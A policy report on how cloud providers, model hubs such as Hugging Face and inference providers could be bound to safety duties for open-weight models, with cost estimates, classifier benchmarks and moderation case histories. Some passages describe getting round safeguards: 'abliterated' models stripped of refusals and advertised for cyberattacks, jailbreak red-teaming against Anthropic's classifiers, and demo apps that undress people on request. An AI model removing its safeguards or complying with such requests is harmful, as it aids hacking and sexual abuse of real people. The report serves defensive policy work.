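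The default filters don't match the frontier pledges well either. In 2025, Microsoft's standard filter categories were hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A question about growing a virus or breaking into a network might not fall into any of them. A customer could therefore leave every default filter on and still lack the safeguards Microsoft would need for a dangerous model of its own.

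Amazon left more to the customer. When it began offering R1 on 30 January 2025, it recommended its filtering product, Bedrock Guardrails, but customers had to set this up themselves. Google's equivalent, Model Armor, is also a separate product that customers can choose to put in front of a model. Most open-weight models on these two clouds therefore had no general filter unless the customer added one. As an exception, Amazon checks what customers upload to Bedrock for child sexual abuse images, blocks requests that contain them, and may report those requests to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children.

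Amazon has gone much further with a closed model. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, the security chief of Amazon's cloud division writes that its red team worked with Anthropic to strengthen the guardrails on Claude Fable 5 before the model returned to Bedrock in 2026. When a request triggers the guardrails, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic also made commitments about how it would respond to reported problems. So Amazon does have people who can test whether another developer's model can be misused for hacking. With an open-weight model, though, whoever released it might not help, and Amazon would have to build and maintain the guardrails itself.

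The large clouds were slower to offer K3 than R1. According to press reports, none of the three offered it at its release in July 2026. Amazon had added Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to Bedrock in December 2025, so K3's absence at release is weak evidence of a safety objection. The model's size, its licence or a shortage of chips could also explain it. Microsoft, a signatory, now lists K3 in Foundry and customers can pay Microsoft for it, but requests go to Fireworks, which signed neither the Seoul commitments nor the Accord. No pledge clearly requires either company to test the model or filter its use.

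Customer terms do impose some rules. For example, Microsoft requires Foundry customers who use Grok to follow xAI's acceptable use policy, and gives xAI the right to enforce it. But the developer decides how strict such rules are, and they bind the customer rather than the cloud provider, so xAI's policy doesn't oblige Microsoft to look for violations.

#### When the customer runs the weights

A customer can also avoid these filters without changing cloud providers. Amazon's announcement of R1 listed several ways to use the model, including renting Amazon's chips and loading the weights onto them. On rented machines, no filter runs unless the customer installs one. Amazon's acceptable use policy still applies, so Amazon can close the account if it learns of a crime, perhaps from the police or a victim.

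In an intermediate case, the customer supplies the weights and the cloud provider runs them. Amazon suggested this for the smaller versions of R1, using a Bedrock feature for importing models. Amazon's service then handles every request to a model that Amazon may never have tested. A pledge limited to models in the catalogue would not cover this case, although Amazon is technically able to filter these requests too.

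### A pledge that names hosts

In April 2024, the child-protection nonprofit Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a network for people working on technology's social effects, published the Safety by Design principles on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Ten companies committed to them at the launch, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Civitai, a hub where people share image-generating models.

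The principles cover the development, deployment and maintenance of models. Under deployment, signatories promise to assess their own models for the ability to produce abuse material, and to add safeguards before hosting them. They also promise to minimise their hosting of third-party models that generate such material, and to have clear rules against those models. Under maintenance, they promise to remove models built to generate abuse material, both from their platforms and from search results. The accompanying paper makes more detailed recommendations, including that hosts go back and assess the models they already store.

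For one type of harm, the three large cloud providers have therefore already accepted the duty missing from their frontier pledges. "Minimises" is a weak verb, and a company could dispute whether it has done enough, but it can't excuse itself by saying the model belongs to someone else.

It is much less clear how well signatories have carried out the principles. They agreed to publish their progress, and Thorn has released reports on Civitai and some other companies. Civitai's reporting includes its own counts of blocked prompts and of models it has acted against. These counts are hard to interpret, since a rise in blocked prompts could mean that the filter has improved or that more people are trying to make abuse material. An outside audit that took a random sample of hosted models and reported how many broke the rules would be more informative.

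Agreement was easier on abuse material than it would be on hacking or biology, because the material is illegal almost everywhere and has no legitimate customers. A hospital, by contrast, has good reasons to ask about biological viruses, and a security company has good reasons to ask about computer viruses. But the companies accepted a harder task in one respect, because testers in the United States can't lawfully generate abuse material to find out whether a model will produce it. They can test whether a model is able to break into a simulated network, as AISI does.

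### Wording that would close the gap

A frontier pledge could borrow the separate duty for third-party models and combine it with the Accord's outside audit. The following draft does this:

> These commitments apply to every general-purpose model that the signatory makes available or runs for customers, whoever developed it, including models in its catalogue that a partner runs. The signatory tests each model, or obtains an independent test, against the capability thresholds it uses for its own models. Until the signatory has the results, customers cannot switch off its safeguards. If a model crosses a threshold, the signatory offers it only with safeguards that have proved effective on that model, and a customer may switch one off only after the signatory has confirmed the customer's identity and approved the use. If a partner runs the model, the catalogue entry names the company responsible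 for each safeguard, and the signatory is responsible for any safeguard the entry does not assign. If a customer runs the weights on rented machines, the signatory acts on credible reports of misuse but need not inspect requests. An independent auditor checks compliance every year and publishes the findings.

The words "or runs" in the first clause extend it to weights that a customer imports. The second clause uses fixed abilities, so being a few months behind doesn't exempt a model. It also lets a cloud provider offer a new model on the day of its release, as long as the filters stay on. The fourth clause covers cases like K3 in Foundry, where each company could otherwise assume that the other was responsible. The fifth leaves a large gap, but closing it would mean inspecting what customers do on machines they rent, and few businesses would accept that.

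### Why a cloud company might refuse

Cost is a weak objection to testing the largest models, though cloud companies would probably raise it. At an assumed $192 an hour for K3's accelerators, 200 hours of testing would cost about $38,000 in computing. Specialists' time would cost more, but the big clouds already employ people who do this work, and several hosts could share the results of one test. The objection is stronger for catalogues with thousands of small models and for imported derivatives. A quick screening test could spare most of these from full testing, and drafters should probably write one into the second clause.

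Competition is a more serious concern. Amazon's security chief notes that customers want new models as quickly as possible. If Bedrock keeps its filters on for two weeks and another host doesn't, some customers will switch, which lowers S in the formula for reach. The cloud companies also sell their own models. Moonshot could reasonably object if Google's staff decided whether K3 was safe enough to compete with Gemini, so an outside tester would be better for models near a threshold.

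Lawyers for the cloud might worry more about what the tests would find. If a company tested K3, found a dangerous ability and kept selling access, it would be in a worse position after an attack than a company that never tested and could say it didn't know what the model could do. Breaking a public promise would make its position worse still. Drafters can't remove this risk without weakening the pledge, though a legislature could give some legal protection to hosts that test and act on the results.

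Customers' privacy is another likely concern. An automatic filter that keeps no record of harmless requests would partly address it, but the third clause still requires the cloud provider to ask certain customers what they are doing and why.

Any one company would find the pledge easier to accept if its rivals were bound too, so the pledge could take effect only once hosts with an agreed share of open-weight traffic, say 70%, had signed. Amazon could then sign early without losing customers to Microsoft in the meantime. But a few large hosts could block the pledge by staying out, so it should also set a date when the duties begin for those who have signed, whatever their share of traffic.

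## Setting duties for model hubs: gating, review and takedown

When someone runs a model on their own machine, no cloud company is involved, and the last company to handle the files is usually a hub, most often Hugging Face. The site has more than 18 million users and over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Nvidia, the chipmaker Huang runs, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia signed the White House Accord, but its signature doesn't obviously cover files that other people upload to a hub.

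A hub has to decide what people may upload, who may download it, how to handle complaints, when to disable a model and what records to keep.

### What people may upload

Hugging Face's content policy bans anything illegal, all sexual material involving minors, sexual content made without the consent of the people shown, and code designed to break into computers, according to an August 2026 copy on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. Before uploading a model, users must also take steps to minimise the risk of it generating child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, a duty that Hugging Face added after pressure from the Australian regulator eSafety. An honest uploader can comply by screening the training images, but someone who built a model to make such material will ignore the duty. Its main effect is therefore to give Hugging Face a clear ground for removing such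 a model later.

Rules like these are harder to apply to a model than to a post. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), a study of Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, attributes the difficulty to a model being both content and a tool.

A model contains content in the sense that people can extract some of its training data. GPT-J, an early open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training text. A model can also combine scattered facts into something that no single document contained, such as a profile of a private person. To review a model, a moderator has to run it and guess what to ask, whereas they can simply read a post.

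As a tool, a model does harm only when someone uses it, usually after downloading it, when the hub can't see what they do. A model trained on racist posts might help a researcher build a hate-speech detector or help a troll flood a forum. A hub can judge a model by the use its uploader intended, by misuse that has happened, or by misuse the model makes possible. Gorwa and Veale compare these three approaches to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability.

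Intention is the easiest to judge because uploaders often state it. In 2019, GitHub quickly removed copies of DeepNude, a program whose only function was to undress women in photographs. It kept a general face-swapping tool whose developers told users not to make inappropriate content with it. But uploaders can easily dodge a rule about intention by writing a blander description, and the rule still needs enforcing. Several copies of DeepNude were on GitHub in late 2023.

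A hub that judges uploads by actual misuse needs evidence from outside the hub, and it can still make a bad decision. In 2021, hacking groups were already exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software when GitHub removed code demonstrating how to exploit them. Security researchers objected, partly because publishing such code after a fix is normal practice and partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub then adopted a narrower policy aimed at attacks that use its own servers to deliver malware.

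A strict rule against hosting models that could be misused would require hubs to remove almost every capable model. Even a narrower rule about what a tool can do may require lawyers to interpret. GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a music-industry complaint in October 2020. It restored youtube-dl after receiving advice that the program didn't bypass any copy protection.

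Gorwa and Veale compared eleven model hubs in November 2023 and found that only Hugging Face and GitHub had policies that explicitly covered more than a model's outputs and use. Civitai's policies did not, although it specialises in customised image models.

### Who may download

Gating is the main control that Hugging Face offers over downloads. Hugging Face's *Gated models* describes a process that the model's author runs:

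1. The author switches on access requests in the model's settings. Every model is ungated until its author does this.
2. The author can add questions to the request form, for example about the user's employer, country or planned use.
3. A user logs in and agrees to share their username and email address with the author.
4. Under automatic approval, which is the default, the user gets the files immediately. Under manual approval, the user waits for the author to accept or reject the request.
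5. The user downloads the files through the browser or with a token that identifies their account.

Each user needs separate approval, so fifty engineers at one company would need fifty approvals. The model's author can later block a user without notice, but this only prevents further downloads.

Gating of this kind is useful to a careful releaser, such as a university that wants to share an early model with researchers it recognises. It is much less useful as a safety measure, because the uploader decides whether to have a gate and whom to let through. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had "abliterated", or stripped of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions to get the files, but that same uploader controlled access.

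The gate also protects only one copy. Anyone who gets through can upload the same files under another name without a gate. The licence may forbid this, but the gating system doesn't prevent it.

A duty on hubs would have to let their staff gate a model even if its author objects. Hugging Face wouldn't need to add much to do this. Its 2023 policy already allowed staff to restrict access to a model instead of removing it, and its gating system can block users in the European Union by IP address if the author asks. Verifying users' identities would be the expensive part, since an email address is weak evidence of who someone is.

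### Demos that run on the hub

Many people never download a model from Hugging Face because they can try it in a Space, a small app that runs in the browser. The app's developer decides whether to filter its inputs and outputs. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), an audit for the nonprofit AI Forensics, used a language model to read the code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. Only 3% checked their outputs, and none checked user inputs. The auditors then asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress an AI-generated person, and seven complied.

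To find out what people wanted from such apps, the auditors set up image-editing Spaces that logged requests and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% (about 53) targeted a minor. To protect privacy, the auditors didn't record who sent each request. A few persistent users could therefore account for many of them, but the numbers are still high for apps that nobody had advertised as sexual.

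Hugging Face reportedly replied that it couldn't technically filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. That may be true, since each Space is a separate program with its own author. But a hub doesn't need a platform-wide filter if it can identify the apps that need filtering. An August update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) describes a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce these images. Hugging Face could run a similar test at upload and refuse to host any app that can produce them until its author adds a filter.

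### How people complain

To report a model on Hugging Face, a user clicks a menu on its page, picks a reason (ethical, legal, not working or other) and writes a description. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, the report then opens a public discussion, whereas reports about comments go to the moderation team.

Public reports let other users add evidence and see whether anyone answers, but they are a poor fit for the most serious complaints. A woman who publicly reports a model made to generate nude images of her would draw attention to it, as would a researcher who reports that a model gives good advice on growing a virus. Hugging Face has a private address for safety reports, but hubs should make private reporting the default for both kinds of complaint.

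Copyright complaints have the most developed procedure. The rightsholder emails a takedown notice, the uploader can send a counter-notice, and the rightsholder then has 14 US business days to take legal action. Uploaders who dispute a moderation decision can write to a separate address. For account suspensions, however, ConductAtlas found no notice period and no deadline for answering a complaint.

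### When the hub disables a model

Hugging Face can remove a model, disable access to it, rank it lower or close the uploader's account. Four episodes show how its staff have used these powers.

The first was in the summer of 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan. Kilcher had trained GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously racist message board and used the result to post there over 30,000 times. Hugging Face had no content policy to apply, only terms that let it remove anything that concerned it. After three days, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that made it easy to use. Staff eventually blocked the model completely. GPT-J and the posts were still public, so anyone with Kilcher's skills could have recreated it.

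A year later, Hugging Face removed two models that imitated the singing voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder who made one of the decisions said that the licence of the underlying voice software banned political uses and that Hugging Face's own rules banned impersonation without consent. Models that imitated Joe Biden's singing voice stayed up. The request to remove one Xi model was dated 22 August 2023, and the model was gone by November, so the decision took three months at most. Hugging Face blacked out part of the request before publishing it, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from the software's author, a Chinese official or an ordinary user. It published no request for the other model.

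Removing models for breaching their licences sets a bad precedent for a hub. Uploaders can choose or write almost any licence. The licence of Baichuan 2, a Chinese model, requires users to obey Chinese law, so a hub that promised to enforce every licence would have to enforce that requirement too. GitHub handled a similar request differently in 2021. It was asked to remove Xi voice models under Chinese law, and many of them stayed accessible in Europe.

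The sexual deepfake models are the clearest failure because the rule against them was clear. Most were LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an image model, in this case to produce one person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 deepfake model variants on Civitai and Hugging Face. In July 2025, the news site Transformer looked at some that users had copied from Civitai to Hugging Face. According to its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, one was meant to produce sexual images of a teenage-looking actress. It had been up for almost five months, and stayed up for more than a week after another news site reported on the wider problem. Hugging Face removed some of the models once Transformer sent their addresses, but left others up and didn't ban the main uploaders.

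Eleven months later, the model of the actress was gone. But Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes a user with more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of political figures, and most of the 2025 uploaders still seemed to have accounts. Hugging Face had acted mainly on files that journalists pointed out.

In the latest case, in early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose title included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same user still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 without those words in the title, and that other users openly advertised their models for cyberattacks. Hugging Face didn't explain why it treated these models differently. If it removed the first one because of its title, an uploader can satisfy the rule by renaming the model.

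### What the hub records

Hugging Face publishes the takedown requests it receives from governments and companies. Gorwa and Veale counted ten by November 2023. The count covers only those requests, so it is a poor guide to how many models staff remove on their own initiative or after users' reports. In July 2026, Senator Margaret Hassan asked for such figures in a letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), including how many apps Hugging Face had identified as able to make non-consensual sexual images and how many it had removed.

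The public also learns little from the page of a disabled model. On its *Undress_AI* page, for example, Hugging Face says that the app broke the content policy but doesn't name the rule. A useful record would give the rule, the evidence, the decision-maker's role, and the dates of the upload, the first report and the decision. The hub could withhold a victim's name or the details of a dangerous ability and still publish the rest.

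For gated models, the author can download a list of the users who requested access, with each user's account name, full name, email address, request time and status. The list doesn't show whether they downloaded the files or what they did with them. If a model later proves dangerous, the hub could at least use such a list to warn people.

### A worked policy for a hub

The following policy sorts models by both capability and evident purpose. A rule based on capability alone would treat security companies and criminals the same way, but if purpose were the only test, the result would depend on how uploaders describe their models.

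| Tier | Which models | At upload | Deadline after a credible report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | No sign of a dangerous ability or banned purpose | Automatic scan; published at once | 7 days to decide |
| Checked | Imitates a real person, edits photographs of people, or crosses a capability threshold with its safeguards intact | Automatic test, then a reviewer looks before the model appears in search | 2 days to decide |
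| Restricted | Crosses a capability threshold and has had its safeguards removed | Specialist review; the hub approves each downloader | 5 days to decide, with new approvals paused |
| Banned | Name, description, training data or test results show a purpose the policy forbids | Not published; staff check the uploader's other files | Hidden within 24 hours, then reviewed |

The automatic scan reads the name, description and sample images, identifies the stated parent model, and compares the files with those the hub has already removed. The file comparison catches exact copies under new names, but detecting altered copies requires tracing methods that researchers are developing. If a model crossed a threshold, any model made from it starts with the same result, so the hub doesn't have to repeat expensive tests on every derivative.

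Staff can't lawfully generate child abuse material to test an image model, so these models need a different test. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes methods for checking the model itself for signs that it was trained on such material, without generating images. These methods still need to be tested in controlled experiments, so a hub should use them to choose files for human review, not to remove models automatically.

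The deadlines differ because some mistakes do more harm than others. Hiding a harmless image model for a day does its author little harm, while a day's delay can do lasting damage to someone depicted in fake nudes that are circulating. Removing a hacking tool too hastily could hurt defenders, as GitHub found, and the hub's control over downloads limits the damage while specialists review the tool.

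Under this policy, the Xi and Biden singing models would both be in the checked tier, and staff would have to make the same decision on both or explain the difference. The hub would restrict both abliterated GLM-5.3 models if tests put GLM-5.3 above the hacking threshold, regardless of the models' titles. It would ban the deepfake LoRAs at upload, since many of their filenames included the names of a celebrity and a pornographic image generator.

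The most debatable choice is to leave a powerful model in the checked tier while its safeguards are intact, because a skilled criminal can quickly remove them with free tools. However, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that there is a difference between criminals removing a model's safeguards themselves and a site handing out stripped models to everyone. Restricting the originals as well would make that harder for criminals, but the hub would have to vet everyone who wanted a popular new model, and most of them could get it elsewhere.

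#### How many staff it needs

Hugging Face grew from about 300,000 models in August 2023 to over 3 million in September 2026, an average of roughly 2,400 more a day. The estimate below assumes 4,000 uploads a day to allow for growth. The case numbers and times are invented, and a hub should replace them with its own after a trial. Each reviewer handles cases for six hours a day, five days a week, and the hub needs cover on all seven days:

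reviewers = cases per day × hours per case ÷ 6 × 7/5

| Work | Cases per day | Time per case | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked uploads | 120 | 15 minutes | 7 |
| Restricted uploads | 4 | 10 hours | 10 specialists |
| Requests to download restricted models | 500 | 5 minutes | 10 |
| Banned uploads | 20 | 30 minutes | 3 |
| Reports about any model | 300 | 10 minutes | 12 |

Open models need no reviewer unless someone reports them. The total is 42 people, who would cost $8.4 million a year at an assumed $200,000 each. That is about 8% of the $100 million annual run rate that Delangue announced in June 2026. Hugging Face could afford this, particularly with Nvidia as its owner. A small hub probably couldn't, but it could refuse models in the restricted tier so that it wouldn't need specialists.

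Download requests are the least certain item. If 50,000 people a day requested a restricted model, the hub would need nearly 1,000 reviewers for those requests alone, so it would have to automate most identity checks.

Reviewing the models already on the site is a separate job. If 3% of the 3 million models need a 15-minute review, the work would take 22,500 hours, or about 17 reviewers for a year. A hub can start with the riskiest models. Stokel-Walker reports that in July Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. At 15 minutes each, five reviewers could check them in about three months.

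### Signs that the policy is failing

Inconsistent decisions are the easiest failure for outsiders to notice, but the hub can look for them before outsiders do. Each month, it could give 100 past cases to a second reviewer who doesn't know the original decisions. These could include matched pairs, such as the same kind of model for two different politicians. If the reviewers often disagree, the rule is too vague or their training is poor.

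Renamed copies of removed files are a sign that staff are removing files without dealing with the uploaders. Thirty days after each removal, the hub should search for matching files and check the uploader's newer models. It should also watch for banned models arriving from other sites. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users moved more than 5,000 banned models from Civitai to Hugging Face.

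The hub should publish the median time from first report to decision and the time for the slowest tenth of cases, since an average can hide a model that stayed up for months. Timing should start when anyone, including a journalist, gives the hub enough information to find the model. When Transformer asked about the deepfake models in 2025, Hugging Face's spokesperson suggested reporting them through the site or by email. A hub that counts only reports made through those channels could technically meet every deadline while a model it has read about in the news stays online.

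## Setting duties for inference providers: classifiers, monitoring and customer checks

Unlike a hub, an inference provider can block a single request or cut off a customer while the model is in use. An agreement could require providers to use these powers in five ways, listed from least to most burdensome.

| Duty | What the provider does | Main burden | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Bans certain uses in the customer contract | Lawyers' time | Anyone who ignores the contract |
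| Safety classifier | Checks requests and outputs automatically and blocks harmful ones | Computing, delay, wrong refusals | Harm spread over many innocent-looking requests |
| Misuse logging | Keeps requests and outputs for a limited time and looks for patterns | Customers' privacy | People who divide their work among several providers |
| Identity checks | Confirms who a customer is before giving access | Slower sign-up, personal data to protect | Stolen accounts, and the users of a customer's app |
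| Incident reports | Investigates serious misuse and tells a named body | Investigators, legal exposure | Misuse that nobody detected |

Incident reports come last because a provider can't write a useful one without logs and someone to study them. Usage terms cost almost nothing, and most providers already have them. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), such policies list banned content and allow the company to limit or ban users who generate it. However, they don't help a provider detect violations.

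### From request to decision

A safety classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards. A typical system works like this:

1. A request arrives, and the provider's software passes it to the classifier.
2. The classifier returns a label, or a score for how likely the request is to be harmful.
3. If the score is above a threshold, the software refuses the request, sends it for a slower and more accurate check, or hands it to a weaker model.
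4. Otherwise the main model starts its answer. The classifier checks the text in batches as it appears, and the software can stop the answer halfway.
5. The provider records any alarm against the customer's account, if its terms allow this.

Lowering the threshold at which a classifier blocks requests catches more misuse but also refuses more harmless requests. In *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent test of 33 filters, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard caught 82.3% of harmful requests in its loose mode and 94.9% in its strict mode, which also blocks requests the classifier labels "controversial". The classifier's developer normally supplies a default threshold and the provider can change it, but a customer who is allowed to switch the filter off can bypass both settings.

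With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the provider writes the rules in ordinary language. The model returns its reasoning, a verdict and a list of the rules broken, as *FinVault* (2026) describes. *AprielGuard* (2025) notes that gpt-oss-safeguard comes with no default policy, so two hosts could run the same classifier and block different things. It would therefore be better for an agreement to require a result, such as a minimum share of harmful test requests caught and a maximum share of harmless ones refused, than to only name a tool.

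### How well the available filters work

Providers can download several classifiers and run them on their own machines. *TRACE* (2026) lists Meta's Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard, both from 2025, and Google's ShieldGemma from 2024. Waibl and colleagues tested such classifiers on 300 harmless requests, 1,000 harmful answers, and 1,100 harmful requests in eleven categories, including hacking and weapons of mass destruction. The table also includes Qwen3Guard, which caught the largest number of harmful requests. The table's delay and cost figures are for checking requests one at a time.

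| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmful answers caught | Harmless requests flagged | Delay | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 94.9% | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 89.0% | 90.2% | 0.0% | 0.51 s | $0.08 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 82.3% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

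A host that ran the small ShieldGemma could truthfully say it had a safety classifier while missing four harmful requests in five.

Even the good scores are probably higher than a provider would see in practice. The test requests were unambiguous, and about 40% of the harmful ones came from existing datasets that a filter's developer may have used in training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a test of ten classifiers, reports a 57.2% fall in performance on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks. The scores are also averages, so a filter with a good score could still do badly on biology.

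Requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, known as jailbreaks, are harder still. Waibl and colleagues tested specialised jailbreak detectors and found that the median one flagged 50.4% of harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. The median was 14.2% for general-purpose models used as filters, which were also better at catching real attacks on three of the four datasets. But these models were slower, and the closed ones cost far more.

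The zeros in the table also need caution, because the test used only 300 harmless requests. A filter that flags none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. For a provider handling a million harmless requests, that would mean 13,000 false alarms, compared with 1,000 at a rate of 0.1%.

### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

The best evidence on how much a strong filter adds to computing costs, and how often it refuses requests, comes from Anthropic, a closed developer. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with one classifier for requests and another for answers. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of permitted and forbidden content, used a language model to generate training examples from it, and trained both classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system's successor,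 reports that the original added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

The successor's main classifier reads each answer together with the request that produced it, because some harmful answers look harmless on their own. This "exchange classifier" was more robust than the earlier system but used 50% more compute, so the team screened exchanges with a less compute-intensive check first and sent only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier.

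In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the main model computes while it generates text. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

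Anthropic paid people to attack each version with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counts as serious in the table if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious attacks found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
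|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The cost column shows each filter's cost relative to the other filters, not to the model they guard. If the original 23% also held for the first row, a rough guess is that the last system would add a little under 1% to the cost of running the model.

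The saving is much better established than the gain in robustness over the two-stage cascade. Attackers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious attack. At the cascade's rate they would have found fewer than two, so the difference could easily be due to chance. No attacker found a single method that got the system to answer all eight questions in that much detail. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such methods for the version without the probe, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

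A company that hosts open-weight models can't buy this system, but it could copy the design. A probe needs access to the main model's internal activations, which a company running K3 on its own machines has. Moonshot or a group of hosts could train one probe for K3 and share it. They would have to retest it on each fine-tuned version, since fine-tuning changes the activations.

### Why most alarms are false

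Suppose a provider handles 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

- Harmful requests: 10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100, of which the filter catches 95.
- Harmless requests: 9,999,900, of which it flags about 10,000.
- Share of alarms that are real: 95 ÷ 10,095 = 0.9%.

More than 99 in 100 alarms are false, even though the filter seems very accurate, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, the provider would need about 196 reviewers, assuming the same working hours as for hub staff.

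A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If a slower classifier examines only the flagged requests and keeps 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Nearly half are then real, and four reviewers could handle them, but five more harmful requests are missed each day. This arithmetic optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, when both may wrongly flag a virologist's question. Cunningham and colleagues found that the results of a probe and a separate classifier matched less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which is one reason to combine different kinds of check.

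The second check also lets the provider set the first to flag much more traffic. Anthropic's probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, far too much to refuse outright, but the whole system refused only 0.05%. At 10 million requests a day, that is still 5,000 refusals. If only 100 of the 10 million requests were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes.

A single alarm is therefore a reasonable ground for refusing one answer, but not for closing an account or calling the police. Repeated alarms are better evidence. At the 0.1% rate, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month would trigger one false alarm on average, and would trigger five or more in only about 0.4% of months if the alarms were independent. False alarms often aren't independent, because a security company's harmless requests will trigger the same filter every day, so someone still has to check who the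 customer is.

### Watching customers as well as requests

A filter that keeps no record of earlier requests can't detect a user who repeatedly rewords a refused question or splits an attack into harmless-looking steps. Anthropic therefore stores requests and outputs for its strongest models for at least 30 days, including when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft (Anthropic's *Covered Models* gives the current list of these models).

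*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention policy, and that the ARC Prize Foundation wouldn't run its private test questions on the model for the same reason. Anthropic now offers some customers a temporary exemption from the policy.

Both companies have since proposed ways to look for patterns without holding readable data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes that the logs stay in the customer's cloud account, Anthropic's software scans them, and alerts go to the customer's staff. This should help when a thief has stolen a bank's login, a type of misuse Anthropic has seen. It would help much less if the customer were the attacker, so it suits companies the provider already trusts.

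OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which OpenAI receives a signal giving the type and severity of the activity, but its staff can't read the content. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account. In both designs, software written by the AI company still has to read the data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has published an independent audit.

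#### Identity checks

Logs are more useful if the provider knows who the customer is. An email address and a payment card are enough for most customers of most models. Stronger checks, such as a company registration or an identity document, make sense for customers who want to use a dangerous model with its filter off. These checks would also make bans harder to evade. Some people OpenAI has banned for illegal activity try to return under new accounts.

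An identity check covers only the account holder, which may be an app with a million users. The provider could require the app to assign each user a random, permanent code and attach it to that user's requests. The provider could then block one person without learning their name or shutting down the app.

#### Incident reports

A working system already exists for reporting child sexual abuse material. US law requires companies such as OpenRouter to report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. For hacking or biological weapons, an agreement would have to name a recipient and define what counts as an incident. Providers should report only misuse that a person has confirmed, because the recipient could not review 10,000 alarms a day. A useful report would name the exact model, describe how the safeguard failed, and warn other hosts of the same weights, where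 a banned customer is likely to go next. It could leave out the text of the requests.

### What providers and routers do now

Specialist providers mostly have the first duty in place and treat the others as optional. Together AI's terms ban using the service to develop weapons or malware, according to ConductAtlas. Its *Filter responses of any model with Llama Guard* (2023) describes a safety filter that customers could add to any of more than 100 open models by setting one parameter. Customers had to turn the filter on themselves, as on two of the three large clouds. Together AI's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page lists the newer version as unavailable on its serverless service, where customers share machines and pay per token.

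Fireworks, which runs K3 for Microsoft's customers, doesn't store requests to open models or their outputs by default, according to ConductAtlas. It can close an account with or without notice or cause, but has little stored evidence to help it decide when to do so. The data company Databricks has its own terms for the Kimi models and can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach.

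OpenRouter's documents are the most detailed. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) say that a new user may have to provide an email address or other contact details. Users can pay with cryptocurrency and buy up to $25,000 of credit at a time. Customers must follow each model's own terms and make their users do the same. OpenRouter can ask customers for proof that they comply and suspend them if it reasonably believes they don't. It reserves the right to screen and block requests but accepts no general obligation to do so.

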